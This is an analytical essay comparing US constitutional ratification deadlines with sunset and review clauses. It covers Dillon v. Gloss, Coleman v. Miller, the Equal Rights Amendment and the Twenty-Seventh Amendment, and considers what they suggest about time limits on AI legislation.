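# Ratification deadlines and sunset clauses as a model for time limits on AI rules and commitments

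## Deadlines for adopting a rule and deadlines for keeping it

A ratification deadline is a date by which enough parties must approve a proposal, or it fails. A sunset clause makes a rule already in force expire on a set date unless someone renews it. The best-known ratification deadlines come from the United States, where since 1917 Congress has usually given the states seven years to approve a proposed constitutional amendment. Sunset clauses are much more common. Legislatures have put them into tax, bankruptcy and anti-terrorism laws, emergency health powers, and lately bills on artificial intelligence.

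Time limits on AI rules attract interest because rules can outlast the technology they were written for. After the technology changes, a legislature, standards body or company may keep a rule only because nobody makes the effort to end it. A deadline might help by making inaction end either the proposal, if the deadline falls before the rule takes effect, or the rule itself, if it falls after.

### Amendments and ordinary statutes

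Under Article V of the Constitution, Congress can propose an amendment by a vote of two thirds of the members present in each house, and three quarters of the states, 38 of today's 50, must then ratify it. Congress decides whether state legislatures or special state conventions do the ratifying. The states can also demand a national convention to propose amendments, but none has ever met. The President has no formal role and cannot veto a proposal. Members of Congress have introduced more than 11,000 amendments, but Congress has proposed only 33 and the states have ratified 27, according to *Article V* (2022), a chapter of the Constitution Annotated, the official commentary on the Constitution.

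An amendment becomes part of the Constitution on the day the last state needed approves it. It then has no end date unless its text contains one, and only another amendment, which needs the same two thirds to propose and three quarters to ratify, can remove it. Article V sets no limit on the time between proposal and ratification. The Supreme Court held in *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921) that Congress may set one, but if Congress sets none, a proposal seems to stay open indefinitely.

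An ordinary federal statute needs only a simple majority of those voting in each house (Annenberg Classroom, *Article V*), and then the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It too lasts until someone repeals it. Repeal requires a new statute that goes through the same steps, so a law that could no longer win a majority may survive because one house or the President still supports it. Elbridge Gerry raised this objection in the First Congress, during a debate over whether the Impost Act, an early law on import duties, should have an expiry date. James Madison had proposed the date, and his proposal won. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen recounts the debate and argues that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law.

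### Four kinds of deadline

The word "deadline" covers at least four devices, including ratification deadlines and sunset clauses. A ratification deadline applies to a proposal that has no legal force yet, while a sunset clause applies to a rule already in force. The UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* gives the usual reason for including one, which is to let Parliament decide on the law's merits again after a fixed period. Gersen points out that a law with a sunset clause differs in legal form from a permanent law only in its default: it expires if the legislature does nothing, while a permanent law continues.

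A review clause requires a rule to be re-examined by a set date, but the rule stays in force if no one acts. American communications law, for example, requires the Federal Communications Commission to review its rules for telecommunications providers in every even-numbered year and decide whether competition has made any of them unnecessary. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) found that six of eight recent European Union digital laws soften even the duty to review, with phrases such as "where appropriate".

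How much reviews achieve seems to vary with who is in office. *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, reports that nine US federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little, whereas a later study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time. That 90 percent includes clarifying a sentence as well as abolishing a rule, so it shows how often reviews led to changes more than how often they ended rules.

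A performance deadline is a date by which someone must do what a rule or promise requires. Missing it does not end the rule or promise. Frazier's example is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which missed its statutory deadlines for writing rules under the state's privacy act. A court delayed when those rules could take effect, but the act remained law.

The table compares the four devices. The majorities are those of the American federal system.

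| Device | What happens if nobody acts | Who must act for a different result | By what majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratification deadline | The proposal dies and the Constitution stays as it was | State legislatures or state conventions | Three quarters of the states |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Congress and the President | A simple majority of each house plus the President's signature, or two thirds of each house after a veto |
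| Review clause | The rule stays in force | The reviewing body, then whoever has power to change the rule | None to keep the rule; the usual majority to amend or repeal it |
| Performance deadline | The duty is overdue and the rule stays in force | Whoever owes the performance | None, because no vote is involved |

### A permanent rule with a seven-year limit

A ratification deadline is easy to misread as a limit on how long a rule lasts. The first section of the Eighteenth Amendment, which brought in Prohibition, banned the making, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor. Its third section made the article "inoperative unless it shall have been ratified" by the state legislatures within seven years of Congress submitting it. Someone skimming the text might think Prohibition was meant to last only seven years.

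Congress finished proposing the amendment on December 18, 1917, so the states had until December 1924 to ratify it. They took thirteen months. The Constitution Annotated's *Eighteenth Amendment* (2022) dates ratification by the thirty-sixth of the then 48 states to January 16, 1919, and the ban took effect a year later. Once the amendment was ratified, the deadline in its third section no longer had any legal effect. Prohibition continued for nine years after December 1924, until the states completed ratification of the Twenty-First Amendment on December 5, 1933.

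If the third section had been a sunset clause, it could have ended the ban seven years after ratification, in January 1926, unless Congress and the states renewed it. Prohibition's supporters would then have had to find the votes to keep it. Without such a clause, its opponents needed two thirds of each house and 36 states to repeal it. Congress also sent the repeal to state conventions, the only time it has done so, and the Constitution Annotated suggests that one motive was to get around the temperance lobby, which was still powerful in the state legislatures.

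The National Constitution Center's *Amendment XXI* shows that the repeal of Prohibition also had a seven-year ratification deadline. The states met it with more than six years to spare. Had they missed it, the proposal would have died and Prohibition would have continued. A ratification deadline therefore keeps stale proposals from being adopted but does not end permanent rules. When the proposal is a repeal, the deadline makes the old rule more likely to survive.

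Article V of the Constitution contains a provision with an end date. Until 1808, no amendment could change the clauses that limited Congress's power to restrict the slave trade or to levy certain taxes. The ban on amending them expired on schedule, without anyone having to repeal it.

### Ending a proposal and ending a rule

Under both a ratification deadline and a sunset clause, the people who want a rule must gather votes before a certain day. Otherwise, the proposal lapses under a ratification deadline, and the existing rule expires under a sunset clause. In both cases the reversion point, meaning the legal position that applies if nobody acts by the deadline, is the law as it would be without the rule.

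Supporters of a proposed amendment have to win ratification votes with or without a deadline. The deadline only limits how long the proposal can wait for those votes, and it has no legal force while it waits. A sunset clause, by contrast, applies to a rule already in force, and it requires supporters to win a renewal where opponents would otherwise have to win a repeal. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) call this flipping the burden of proof, and it makes sunset clauses attractive to people who worry about rules surviving through inertia.

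People also plan around a law, whereas few plan around an amendment that may never pass. According to Dickinson and Frazier, a new statute changes business models and creates compliance work, and the people who do that work become a constituency for keeping the statute. This helps explain why bad rules last. It also means that ending a good rule can harm people who planned around it. An expiry date weakens this reliance in advance. Frazier notes that a vague sunset clause leaves firms unsure whether the law will last and how far to adjust to it. A firm that expects a law to expire in two years has some reason to spend as little as it can on compliance until then.

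Different people control the deadline for adopting a rule and the deadline for keeping it. Congress sets a ratification deadline and the states have to meet it, which raises the question of whether Congress can move the deadline once states have begun to vote. Congress did so with the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposal to guarantee equal rights regardless of sex, by adding three years to the original period. Justia's *Proposing a Constitutional Amendment* describes the dispute. Opponents said that states had ratified on the promise that the proposal would expire on time. Supporters replied that Congress could decide what period was reasonable later as well as at the outset, but they accepted that it could not have changed a deadline written into the amendment's text, because states had already ratified that text. A federal district court held that Congress had no power to extend the deadline,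 and the extra time ran out before the Supreme Court could review the ruling. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed with the district court and added that Congress cannot revive an expired proposal without starting the amendment process again.

Sunset clauses raise no comparable doubt, because the legislature that set the date can move it, drop it or repeal the law early by passing an ordinary statute. Congress passed the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 for five years and repealed it after three. Some legislatures write a special renewal procedure into the law. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* gives two examples from 2020: Ireland let both houses continue emergency health powers by resolution, and Scotland allowed two extensions of six months each, up to a maximum of eighteen months. The parliament can change even a maximum like Scotland's by passing another act. A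 sunset date is therefore less firm than a ratification deadline, and anyone who models ordinary legislation on ratification deadlines should expect a weaker limit.

Lapsed amendments and lapsed statutes also cause different losses. When a proposed amendment lapses, its supporters lose the ratifications they have collected and must win another two-thirds vote in Congress, but the law in force does not change. When a statute lapses, the powers, duties and protections it created end. Under the U.S. Code's *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), penalties and liabilities that someone has already incurred generally survive the expiry of a temporary federal statute. Prohibition ended more abruptly. The Twenty-First Amendment had no clause to save pending cases, and the Supreme Court held that courts must dismiss them, including those on appeal; only final convictions stood.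 Drafters can provide for pending cases, as in the Bankruptcy Act of 1800, which let proceedings that had already begun run to completion. *After the sunset*, an article on the residual effect of temporary laws, argues that temporary legislation can go on influencing behavior after it expires, including behavior that never depended on enforcement.

### Two worries about AI rules

Dickinson and Frazier worry that outdated AI rules will persist. They call statutes "sticky" and think AI statutes are especially likely to go wrong because lawmakers write them around current models. For example, a computing-power threshold meant for a handful of the largest models may soon cover many more. Frazier also cites an American rule that requires truck drivers to set out warning triangles when they stop. A driverless truck has nobody to put them out, and regulators have yet to approve the obvious substitute,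 warning lights on the truck. Both writers fear premature regulation and would rather leave most AI harms to the courts. Their examples show that rules can outlast the reasons for them, but finding out how often this happens would take counts and case histories.

The opposite worry is that useful rules will end too soon. An expiry date applies even to a safeguard that works, and its supporters then have to win again, perhaps in a legislature that is busy with something else. They may also have had to accept the date to get the rule passed at all. Bloomberg Law's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reports that New York's limits on replacing state workers with AI expire in July 2028 under a last-minute deal that the governor struck before signing the law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observed that most major provisions of the draft Great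 American AI Act would end after three years, including the transparency duties and the provision that formally establishes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body. The center would have to start defending its new statutory basis soon after gaining it.

The same draft shows that a lapse need not mean less regulation. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it would also displace state laws on the development of AI models for three years. When that preemption ended, the states would regain their power to regulate developers, at about the time the federal duties on developers expired.

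The same law can raise both worries. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* summarizes a study that found the EU's AI rules difficult to change but not difficult to remove. If that is right, the EU could keep an outdated provision for years and then throw out useful ones along with it. An expiry date would help only if lawmakers used the renewal to revise the rules. Frazier doubts that they reliably do, because legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, the evaluation may leave out critical information, and the temporary law then becomes permanent.

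## How the seven-year ratification deadline arose and what the Supreme Court decided

For more than a century, Congress sent amendments to the states with no time limit. Opponents of the Fourteenth Amendment tried to attach a three-year limit in 1866 but failed (Kalfus 1999, *Why Time Limits on the Ratification of Constitutional Amendments Violate Article V*). The first successful attempt came in August 1917, when Senator Warren G. Harding of Ohio moved during the Senate's debate on Prohibition to give the states six years to ratify.

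### Harding's limit

Harding did not favor Prohibition and thought the states should handle it themselves. He told the Senate that his strongest reason for a deadline was to get the question settled. He said voters had long judged candidates "by the wet and dry yardstick" and would keep doing so until the states had decided. The legal scholar Wright (2019), in *Great Variety of Relevant Conditions, Political, Social and Economic*, adds that Harding wanted Congress to get back to the war the country was fighting.

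Some of Harding's colleagues suspected a trick. Senator Frank Brandegee said there was no better way to defeat Prohibition by stealth than to vote for Harding's limit, because the courts might find the limit unconstitutional and throw out the whole amendment. Albert Cummins predicted years of litigation. According to one of Harding's biographers, he privately hoped, as did the "wets" who opposed Prohibition, that many states would still not have ratified the amendment when the six years ended.

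Wright thinks Harding was courting both sides and may have meant to defeat the amendment. The evidence for sabotage is circumstantial, and Harding ultimately voted for the amendment. But Wright has a good argument that Harding wasn't worried about old proposals being revived. Only four were pending in 1917, three of them more than a century old, and no successful amendment had taken longer than about three and a half years to ratify.

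The senators also argued about whether Congress had the power to set a time limit. William Borah, a supporter of Prohibition, said that the Constitution gave the states unlimited time and that Congress could not write a special rule for one proposal. He would have voted for a separate amendment setting a limit for all future amendments. Atlee Pomerene replied that nothing in the Constitution stopped Congress from attaching conditions. John Shields compared the limit to a condition on a presidential pardon, since courts had long held that the power to pardon includes the lesser power to pardon on conditions.

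The Senate adopted Harding's limit by 56 votes to 23, and the House lengthened it to seven years. Kalfus describes seven years as a compromise between supporters of Prohibition (the "drys"), who wanted eight, and opponents (the "wets"), who wanted six. Every later ratification deadline for an amendment has kept the seven-year period.

### From the text to the resolving clause

The limit took time to become routine. When the House debated the Nineteenth Amendment, on women's suffrage, in 1919, Representative Clark of Florida proposed a seven-year limit and lost by 259 votes to 37. He then voted against the amendment itself. In 1924, after the Supreme Court had struck down two federal child labor laws, Congress proposed the Child Labor Amendment, which would have let it regulate the work of people under eighteen. Members of both houses tried to add limits of five or seven years, but every attempt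 failed.

The politics of ratification deadlines had changed by 1932, when Congress was considering the Twentieth Amendment, which moved the dates when presidents and members of Congress take office. Supporters of a limit now argued that without one, proposals might remain pending for decades until states quietly ratified them. Wright attributes the change to the Supreme Court's 1921 ruling, discussed below, that a limit did not void an amendment. After that ruling, opponents could no longer hope to get an amendment struck down in court just by adding a deadline to it. Representative Frear still objected that some state legislatures met only every four years, so a seven-year limit would give them little or no chance to consider a proposal properly.

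Until the 1950s Congress wrote the limit into the text of the amendment, where it remained after ratification even though it no longer had any effect. In 1955 Noel Dowling, a law professor at Columbia, advised a Senate subcommittee to stop "cluttering up" the Constitution and to put the limit in the resolving clause instead. This is the introductory passage in which Congress proposes the amendment and chooses whether state legislatures or conventions will vote on ratification. The proposal then before the subcommittee never reached the states, but Congress followed Dowling's advice from 1960 on.

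| Amendment or proposal | Year Congress proposed it | Place of the seven-year limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eighteenth (Prohibition) | 1917 | Text |
| Nineteenth (women's suffrage) | 1919 | No limit |
| Child Labor | 1924 | No limit |
| Twentieth, Twenty-First and Twenty-Second | 1932, 1933 and 1947 | Text |
| Twenty-Third to Twenty-Sixth | 1960 to 1971 | Resolving clause |
| Equal Rights | 1972 | Resolving clause |
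| District of Columbia representation | 1978 | Both |

### Dillon v. Gloss

The legal challenge Cummins had predicted came quickly. J. J. Dillon, in custody in 1920 for transporting liquor, asked a federal court to release him. He argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was void because Congress had put a time limit in it, and that the National Prohibition Act, which rested on the amendment, was therefore void too. The district judge answered that Article V did not expressly allow time limits but did not forbid them.

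Dillon had to attack the whole amendment, because if the courts struck out only the limit, the ban on liquor and the charge against him would survive. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the amendment had won a two-thirds vote in Congress only because of the limit, and that the limit had rushed the states. The second argument was weak, since the states had ratified the amendment in thirteen months and could have taken almost six more years. The government replied that even if the limit was invalid, the Court could strike the limit and keep the rest.

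The justices ruled unanimously against Dillon in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921). They asked what Article V's silence about time implied, and gave three reasons for thinking that ratification should follow fairly soon after proposal:

1. Proposal and ratification are steps in a single endeavor, so they should not be far apart.
2. Congress proposes an amendment only when it thinks one necessary, so the states should deal with it promptly.
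3. Ratification expresses the approval of the people and binds everyone. The approvals must therefore come close enough together to show "the will of the people in all sections at relatively the same period".

The third reason has the most substance. If states ratify one by one over sixty years, three quarters of them may eventually approve an amendment that three quarters never wanted at the same time. The justices pointed to four proposals, dating from 1789 to 1861, and called the idea that a later generation could complete their ratification "untenable".

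In *Dillon v. Gloss*, the Supreme Court concluded that the states must ratify an amendment within a reasonable time, that Congress may fix that time in advance so that nobody has to guess, and that seven years was reasonable. People sometimes credit *Coleman v. Miller*, decided eighteen years later, with upholding the seven-year limit, but *Coleman* concerned a proposed amendment that had no limit.

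How much *Dillon* settled is still in dispute. Wright points out that the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment within its time limit, so the Court only had to decide whether including the limit made the amendment invalid. Foley (2023), a law professor, argues in her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Written Statement of Elizabeth Price Foley*, that the Court must have thought the limit enforceable, or Dillon's conviction would not have stood. That does not follow, because the government had offered the Court a way to uphold the conviction without relying on the limit. Still, the justices wrote that they had "no doubt" of Congress's power to fix a definite period, and a period that ends with no consequence would hardly be definite. Wright is probably right that the Court did not have to decide whether the limit was enforceable, but Foley is probably right that the justices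 thought it was.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected all three reasons in 1992, when the states completed the Twenty-Seventh Amendment two centuries after Congress proposed it. According to Justia's summary of its memorandum, the office argued that two steps in one process can be far apart in time, that the last states to ratify evidently do think the amendment necessary, and that a consensus need not form all at once. The office wanted a rule that officials could apply mechanically, by counting states. Its objections seriously weaken the case for an unwritten "reasonable time", but they weaken the case for a written deadline much less, since officials can apply a date mechanically too.

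### Coleman v. Miller

By the end of 1931, only six states had ratified the Child Labor Amendment, and nineteen had formally rejected it. Fourteen states then ratified it in 1933 alone, including four that had earlier rejected it.

Kansas had rejected the amendment in January 1925 and took it up again in January 1937. The state senate split twenty to twenty, and the lieutenant governor, who presided, cast the deciding vote in favor. The lower house also approved it. Twenty-four legislators then sued to make the secretary of the senate erase the record of approval. They argued that the lieutenant governor was not part of the "legislature" to which Article V gives the vote, that Kansas had lost its power to ratify by rejecting the amendment, and that the proposal had expired after nearly thirteen years. The Kansas supreme court ruled against them on every point.

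In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court let the Kansas ruling stand, but for different reasons. The justices said they were equally divided on the lieutenant governor's vote, though the court had nine members, and gave no opinion on it. On the earlier rejection, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes relied on Congress's 1868 declaration that the Fourteenth Amendment was ratified, which counted states that had first rejected it and two that had tried to withdraw their approval. Hughes took this to mean that such questions belong to Congress.

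Hughes called the passage of time the more serious question. The legislators wanted the Court to apply the reasonable time limit that *Dillon* had found in Article V, and their lawyers suggested ways to measure it. Successful amendments since the Bill of Rights had taken about a year and a half on average, and the slowest had taken just under three years and seven months. Congress itself had set seven-year deadlines. Hughes found no legal standard in these figures. A court would also have to decide whether the economy had changed so much since 1924 that the amendment no longer met the need behind it, or whether that need had grown. He thought judges could not properly take evidence on conditions across the whole country, but Congress could weigh them.

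Whether too much time had passed was therefore a political question, which the elected branches decide and courts do not review. Congress would answer it if three quarters of the states ever ratified.

In *Coleman*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided only that Kansas officials could certify their state's vote and that Congress would later judge whether it had come in time. Congress never had to, because only 28 of the necessary 36 states ratified. The case is often misread as a ruling that the old proposal was still open, perhaps partly because the Kansas court did hold that. Wright also overstates *Coleman* by describing it as holding that amendments contain no implied time limit. Hughes called *Dillon*'s reasons "cogent" as support for Congress's power to set a date, and refused only to let judges set one when Congress had not.

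Other justices disagreed with him in opposite directions. Hugo Black, writing for four of them, thought the entire amending process was political "from submission until an amendment becomes part of the Constitution". He argued that courts should stay out of it altogether and should reject *Dillon* so far as it tried to restrict Congress. Felix Frankfurter added, for the same four, that the legislators had no right to sue, because whether an amendment can still be ratified concerns every citizen equally. Pierce Butler and James McReynolds dissented. They followed *Dillon*, thought thirteen years was plainly too long, and complained that the Court had left the question to Congress when no one had argued for that.

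Seven of the nine justices refused to judge the delay, but no majority agreed on a reason. The Independence Institute's *The Famous Case of Coleman v. Miller* says the popular belief that Congress has total control over amendments comes from Black's opinion, which was one vote short of a majority.

Hughes's solution also has a weakness. Kalfus reports that the law professor Walter Dellinger objected that Article V gives Congress no role in approving ratifications once the states have finished. Congress had approved ratifications only once before, in 1868. The Court had also held in *Dillon* that the Eighteenth Amendment became law on the day the last necessary state ratified it, thirteen days before the Secretary of State proclaimed it. If Dellinger is right, Congress has no later chance to decide that the ratifications came too late. A proposal without a deadline could then have no enforceable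 time limit, since the courts will not supply one.

### Do deadlines violate Article V?

Kalfus and Wright both argue that Congress had no power to set these limits. Article V leaves ratification to the states and makes an amendment valid "when ratified". Wright notes that the framers feared Congress would block amendments that reduced its own power, so they let the states demand a convention. Article V's silence about time limits should therefore count against Congress. Wright also thinks states are the better judges of whether a proposal is out of date, since a legislature that ratifies one after thirty years must think it is still needed.

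Kalfus also argues from later cases. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one house of Congress cancel executive decisions, and in 1998 it struck down a law that let the President cancel parts of statutes already signed. In both cases Congress had changed a lawmaking procedure set by the Constitution. Kalfus thinks the Court would review deadlines as strictly today, and that in 1921 it did not see how much power a deadline takes from the states.

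Defenders of deadlines argue that Congress's power to propose amendments includes the power to attach conditions, including a deadline. Foley relies on the statement in *Dillon* that what the Constitution reasonably implies is as much a part of it as what it expresses. Some scholars compare a proposed amendment to a contract offer, where the person making the offer can decide how long it stays open.

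The comparison is limited because Congress did not write the procedure under which it makes its offers. Kalfus gives the example of a proposal that requires all the states to ratify. Congress surely could not impose that, so there must be some terms it cannot set. But requiring unanimity would contradict the three-quarters threshold in Article V, while a deadline conflicts with nothing in the text. The case against deadlines therefore has to rest on the general balance between Congress and the states, which is much vaguer than an explicit threshold.

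Deadlines also help proposals to pass Congress. Martha Griffiths, who sponsored the Equal Rights Amendment, said its limit answered the objection that the amendment should not hang "over our head forever", and Foley calls the limit a compromise that made the two-thirds vote possible. If a court removed such a limit, the states would be ratifying something that two thirds of Congress may never have supported. Dillon's lawyers made a similar argument about Prohibition. Wright rightly observes that nobody could know how that vote would have gone without the limit, but this leaves it uncertain whether two thirds would have supported the amendment.

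Even people who accept that Congress can set ratification deadlines disagree about where that power comes from. In *Dillon*, the Court tied it to Congress's power to choose whether state legislatures or conventions ratify an amendment. The Independence Institute reads *Coleman* as tying it to the power to propose amendments, which would let Congress set deadlines for its own proposals but not for those of a national convention.

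### Why the place of the limit matters

When the limit is in the text of an amendment, the states vote on it along with the rest. Borah thought this was circular, because the limit has no legal force until the states ratify, and by then it no longer serves a purpose. Kalfus reports that Dellinger answered by comparing a limit in the text to a time bomb. If the states ratify too late, they adopt an article whose own text makes it inoperative, so the limit needs no legal force before ratification. This seems right, and even Wright, who thinks all deadlines are unconstitutional, grants at one point that such a proposal could expire on its own terms.

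A limit in the resolving clause cannot work that way, because the clause never becomes part of the Constitution. The limit binds the states only if Congress had the power to bind them. It may also be easier to change. Before she joined the Supreme Court, Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that the clause is ordinary legislation, which a later Congress could amend by a simple majority. Wright agrees and adds that courts do not usually let a preamble limit the text that follows it.

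Foley answers that it makes no difference whether the deadline is in the resolving clause or the amendment's text. The states receive both together, so they have the same notice of the date, and Foley argues that Congress's role ends once it has sent them out. Foley also cites *Coleman* as saying that Congress may put a limit in either place, but the cited sentence only records that the Child Labor Amendment had no limit in either. *Dillon* does not settle whether the placement matters. The Court derived the power to set a deadline from Congress's choice of how the states ratify, which Congress announces in the resolving clause, but the deadline in that case was in the amendment's text.

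Dowling's tidier drafting had therefore made the deadline less secure, apparently by accident. In 1978, while Congress debated whether to extend the deadline for the Equal Rights Amendment, it was also preparing a proposed amendment to give the District of Columbia full representation. The draft put the deadline in the resolving clause. Committee members added a second deadline to the amendment's text so that no later Congress could extend or waive it.

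## What became of amendments with and without a deadline

Only two proposed amendments have run out of time: the District of Columbia amendment, which had an extra deadline in its text, and the Equal Rights Amendment, whose only deadline was in the resolving clause. The states ratified nine of the ten other amendments Congress has sent them since 1917. The tenth, the Child Labor Amendment, had no deadline and is still formally open.

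| Amendment or proposal | Proposed | Place of the seven-year limit | Time to ratify | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eighteenth (Prohibition) | December 1917 | Text | 13 months | Ratified January 1919 |
| Nineteenth (women's suffrage) | June 1919 | No limit | 14 months | Ratified August 1920 |
| Child Labor | June 1924 | No limit | Not ratified | 28 of the 36 states needed; still pending |
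| Twentieth (start of terms) | March 1932 | Text | 11 months | Ratified January 1933 |
| Twenty-First (repeal of Prohibition) | February 1933 | Text | 9½ months | Ratified December 1933 |
| Twenty-Second (two terms for presidents) | March 1947 | Text | 3 years 11 months | Ratified February 1951 |
| Twenty-Third (presidential votes for Washington, D.C.) | June 1960 | Resolving clause | 9 months | Ratified March 1961 |
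| Twenty-Fourth (ban on poll taxes) | August 1962 | Resolving clause | 17 months | Ratified January 1964 |
| Twenty-Fifth (presidential succession) | July 1965 | Resolving clause | 19 months | Ratified February 1967 |
| Twenty-Sixth (voting at eighteen) | March 1971 | Resolving clause | 3 months | Ratified July 1971 |
| Equal Rights | March 1972 | Resolving clause | Not ratified in time | 35 of the 38 states needed; lapsed June 1982, after an extension |
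| District of Columbia representation | August 1978 | Both | Not ratified | 16 of the 38 states needed; lapsed August 1985 |

### How often the limit mattered

Ten of the twelve proposals had a limit, and the states ratified eight of those ten with at least three years to spare. The median time for the nine successful amendments, including the Nineteenth, which had no limit, was 13 months. The limits do not seem to have sped up ratification. The states took about as long to ratify the Nineteenth Amendment as the Eighteenth, which had a limit, and they ratified each of the first seventeen amendments, which had no limits, within four years.

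The District of Columbia amendment was 22 states short when it lapsed, so more time would probably not have saved it. That leaves the Equal Rights Amendment. Three states ratified it decades after the deadline, which brought the total to 38. If there had been no deadline, and if states cannot take back a ratification, it would have become part of the Constitution in January 2020. But four states had voted to withdraw. If those votes count, the total is only 34 and the amendment would have failed anyway. (A fifth state, South Dakota, withdrew only on the condition that the seven years ran out, so without a deadline its ratification would have stood.)

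The limit therefore decided the outcome at most once in ten cases. Ten cases are too few to predict well how often it would do so in future. They also aren't a random sample, since Congress proposes only what two thirds of each house will support, and most proposals that popular are ratified quickly. Even for a random sample of ten, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The count also misses any effect a limit has before the proposal reaches the states, such as winning over doubtful members of Congress.

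### Proposals without a limit

Besides the Child Labor Amendment, three older proposals are still formally pending because Congress gave them no deadline:

- A 1789 proposal set a formula for the size of the House of Representatives. It came within one state of ratification in 1792.
- An 1810 proposal would take citizenship away from anyone who accepted a title of nobility from a foreign government.
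- An 1861 proposal, meant to keep the slave states in the Union, would have barred any amendment that let Congress abolish slavery within a state. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery nationwide four years later.

The Child Labor Amendment also lost its purpose after Congress restricted child labor by ordinary statute in 1938 and the Supreme Court upheld the statute in 1941. In theory, the amendment could still take effect if ten more states ratified it.

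Proposals like these worried some of the senators who debated Prohibition in 1917. *Ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment* (2020), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, quotes Senator Henry Ashurst, who did not want to leave posterity a mass of amendments "floating around in a cloudy, nebulous, hazy way". He would have accepted a limit as long as twenty years. The four proposals have done no harm so far, because an open proposal has no effect until people want it again.

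One amendment that Congress proposed without a deadline, in 1789, was revived almost two centuries later. It said that no change in the pay of members of Congress should take effect until after the next House election. Six states had ratified it by the end of 1791, according to Murrill's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 1*, and Ohio followed in 1873 to protest against a congressional pay raise. In 1982 Gregory Watson, an undergraduate at the University of Texas, argued in a politics paper that the states could still adopt the amendment because Congress had set no deadline. He got a C, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 4*, and his instructor reportedly called the amendment a "dead letter". Watson then campaigned for it in the state legislatures. Voters were angry about congressional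 pay raises, and more than 30 states ratified it between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s.

Michigan supplied the last vote needed on May 7, 1992, more than 202 years after Congress proposed the amendment. Flanigan (1992), then acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, advised that it had taken effect that day. The Archivist of the United States, who publishes new amendments, certified it on May 18. Some members of Congress had talked of a formal review, but the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that Congress sensed the public mood and held no hearings. On May 20, both houses voted overwhelmingly to accept the amendment.

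In *Dillon v. Gloss*, the Supreme Court cited the proposal that became the Twenty-Seventh Amendment as one that later generations could not plausibly complete. After its acceptance in 1992, proposals without a deadline no longer needed a contemporaneous consensus in practice. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Eighteenth Amendment, the subject of *Dillon*, had a deadline, so the justices did not need to say what happens without one. No court has ruled on whether that argument was right.

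The Twenty-Seventh Amendment's ratification is weaker evidence against the idea of consensus than a gap of two centuries suggests. Most of the ratifying states acted within about ten years, so the amendment did have broad support in 1992. But it still needed the old votes, since the official count on May 7 would have been 31 without Ohio and the six states from the first years. It is also unclear whether Article V has no time requirement or whether Congress simply waived it. *Coleman v. Miller* would support a waiver, because it left the question of delay to Congress. The difference would matter if ten more states ratified the Child Labor Amendment. It would become law at once if Article V has no time requirement, but otherwise Congress would have to decide whether a century was too long.

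### The Equal Rights Amendment up to 1982

Members of Congress first introduced an equal rights amendment in 1923. The Senate approved versions in 1950 and 1953, but the House did not act on them. In 1970 the House passed one with no time limit, by 352 votes to 15. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, had complained during the debate that the amendment "could roam around State legislatures for 50 years". The Senate added a seven-year limit that year but never took a final vote. Both houses approved the amendment in the next Congress, with the limit in the resolving clause, which gave the states until March 22, 1979.

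Celler had tried to put a limit in the resolving clause forty years earlier, when the House debated the Twentieth Amendment. Representative Lamar Jeffers told him it would be "of no avail" there. Another member thought it safer to copy the form that the Supreme Court had already upheld. The House kept the limit in the amendment's text. The Office of Legal Counsel found no sign that anyone repeated Jeffers's warning when Congress began putting limits in the resolving clause in 1960, or in the debates of the early 1970s. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in 1979 that supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment had thought the limit harmless.

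States ratified the Equal Rights Amendment quickly at first, with 22 doing so in 1972 and eight more in 1973. Only three ratified it in 1974, one in 1975 and one, Indiana, in 1977, for a total of 35. Meanwhile, Nebraska, Tennessee and Idaho voted to withdraw their ratifications, and Kentucky followed in 1978.

In 1977 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that Congress could extend the deadline for the Equal Rights Amendment before it expired. The office reasoned that because the deadline was outside the amendment's text, it was a detail that Congress could change by a simple majority. Supporters asked for seven more years and settled for a little over three, until June 30, 1982. The House passed the extension by 233 votes to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 36. Both votes fell short of the two thirds needed to propose an amendment, which would have been 282 votes in the House and 64 in the Senate.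 President Carter signed the extension to show his support, although he said that the Constitution did not require his signature.

No more states ratified during the extension. Idaho and others sued, and in 1981 a federal district court ruled that Congress could not extend the deadline. The judge said that Congress could not change the period halfway through, just as it could not switch from state legislatures to conventions halfway through. He also upheld Idaho's withdrawal of its ratification because he thought that counting withdrawals gave a truer picture of what people wanted (Shimabukuro, 2023, *The Equal Rights Amendment*). The Supreme Court put the ruling on hold and agreed to hear the case. After the extended deadline passed, the justices vacated the ruling and had the case dismissed as moot.

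The Office of Legal Counsel argued in 2020 that the Supreme Court must have considered the deadline valid, because otherwise the case would not have been moot. The inference is reasonable, but the order gave no reasons, and no party had argued that the deadline was unenforceable. A federal appeals court later declined to rely on it.

Nearly everyone accepted in 1982 that the amendment had failed. Campaign leaders conceded defeat, and supporters in Congress introduced a new proposal, which fell short of the required two-thirds majority in the House in 1983. Apart from the extension, the deadline had worked as intended up to that point.

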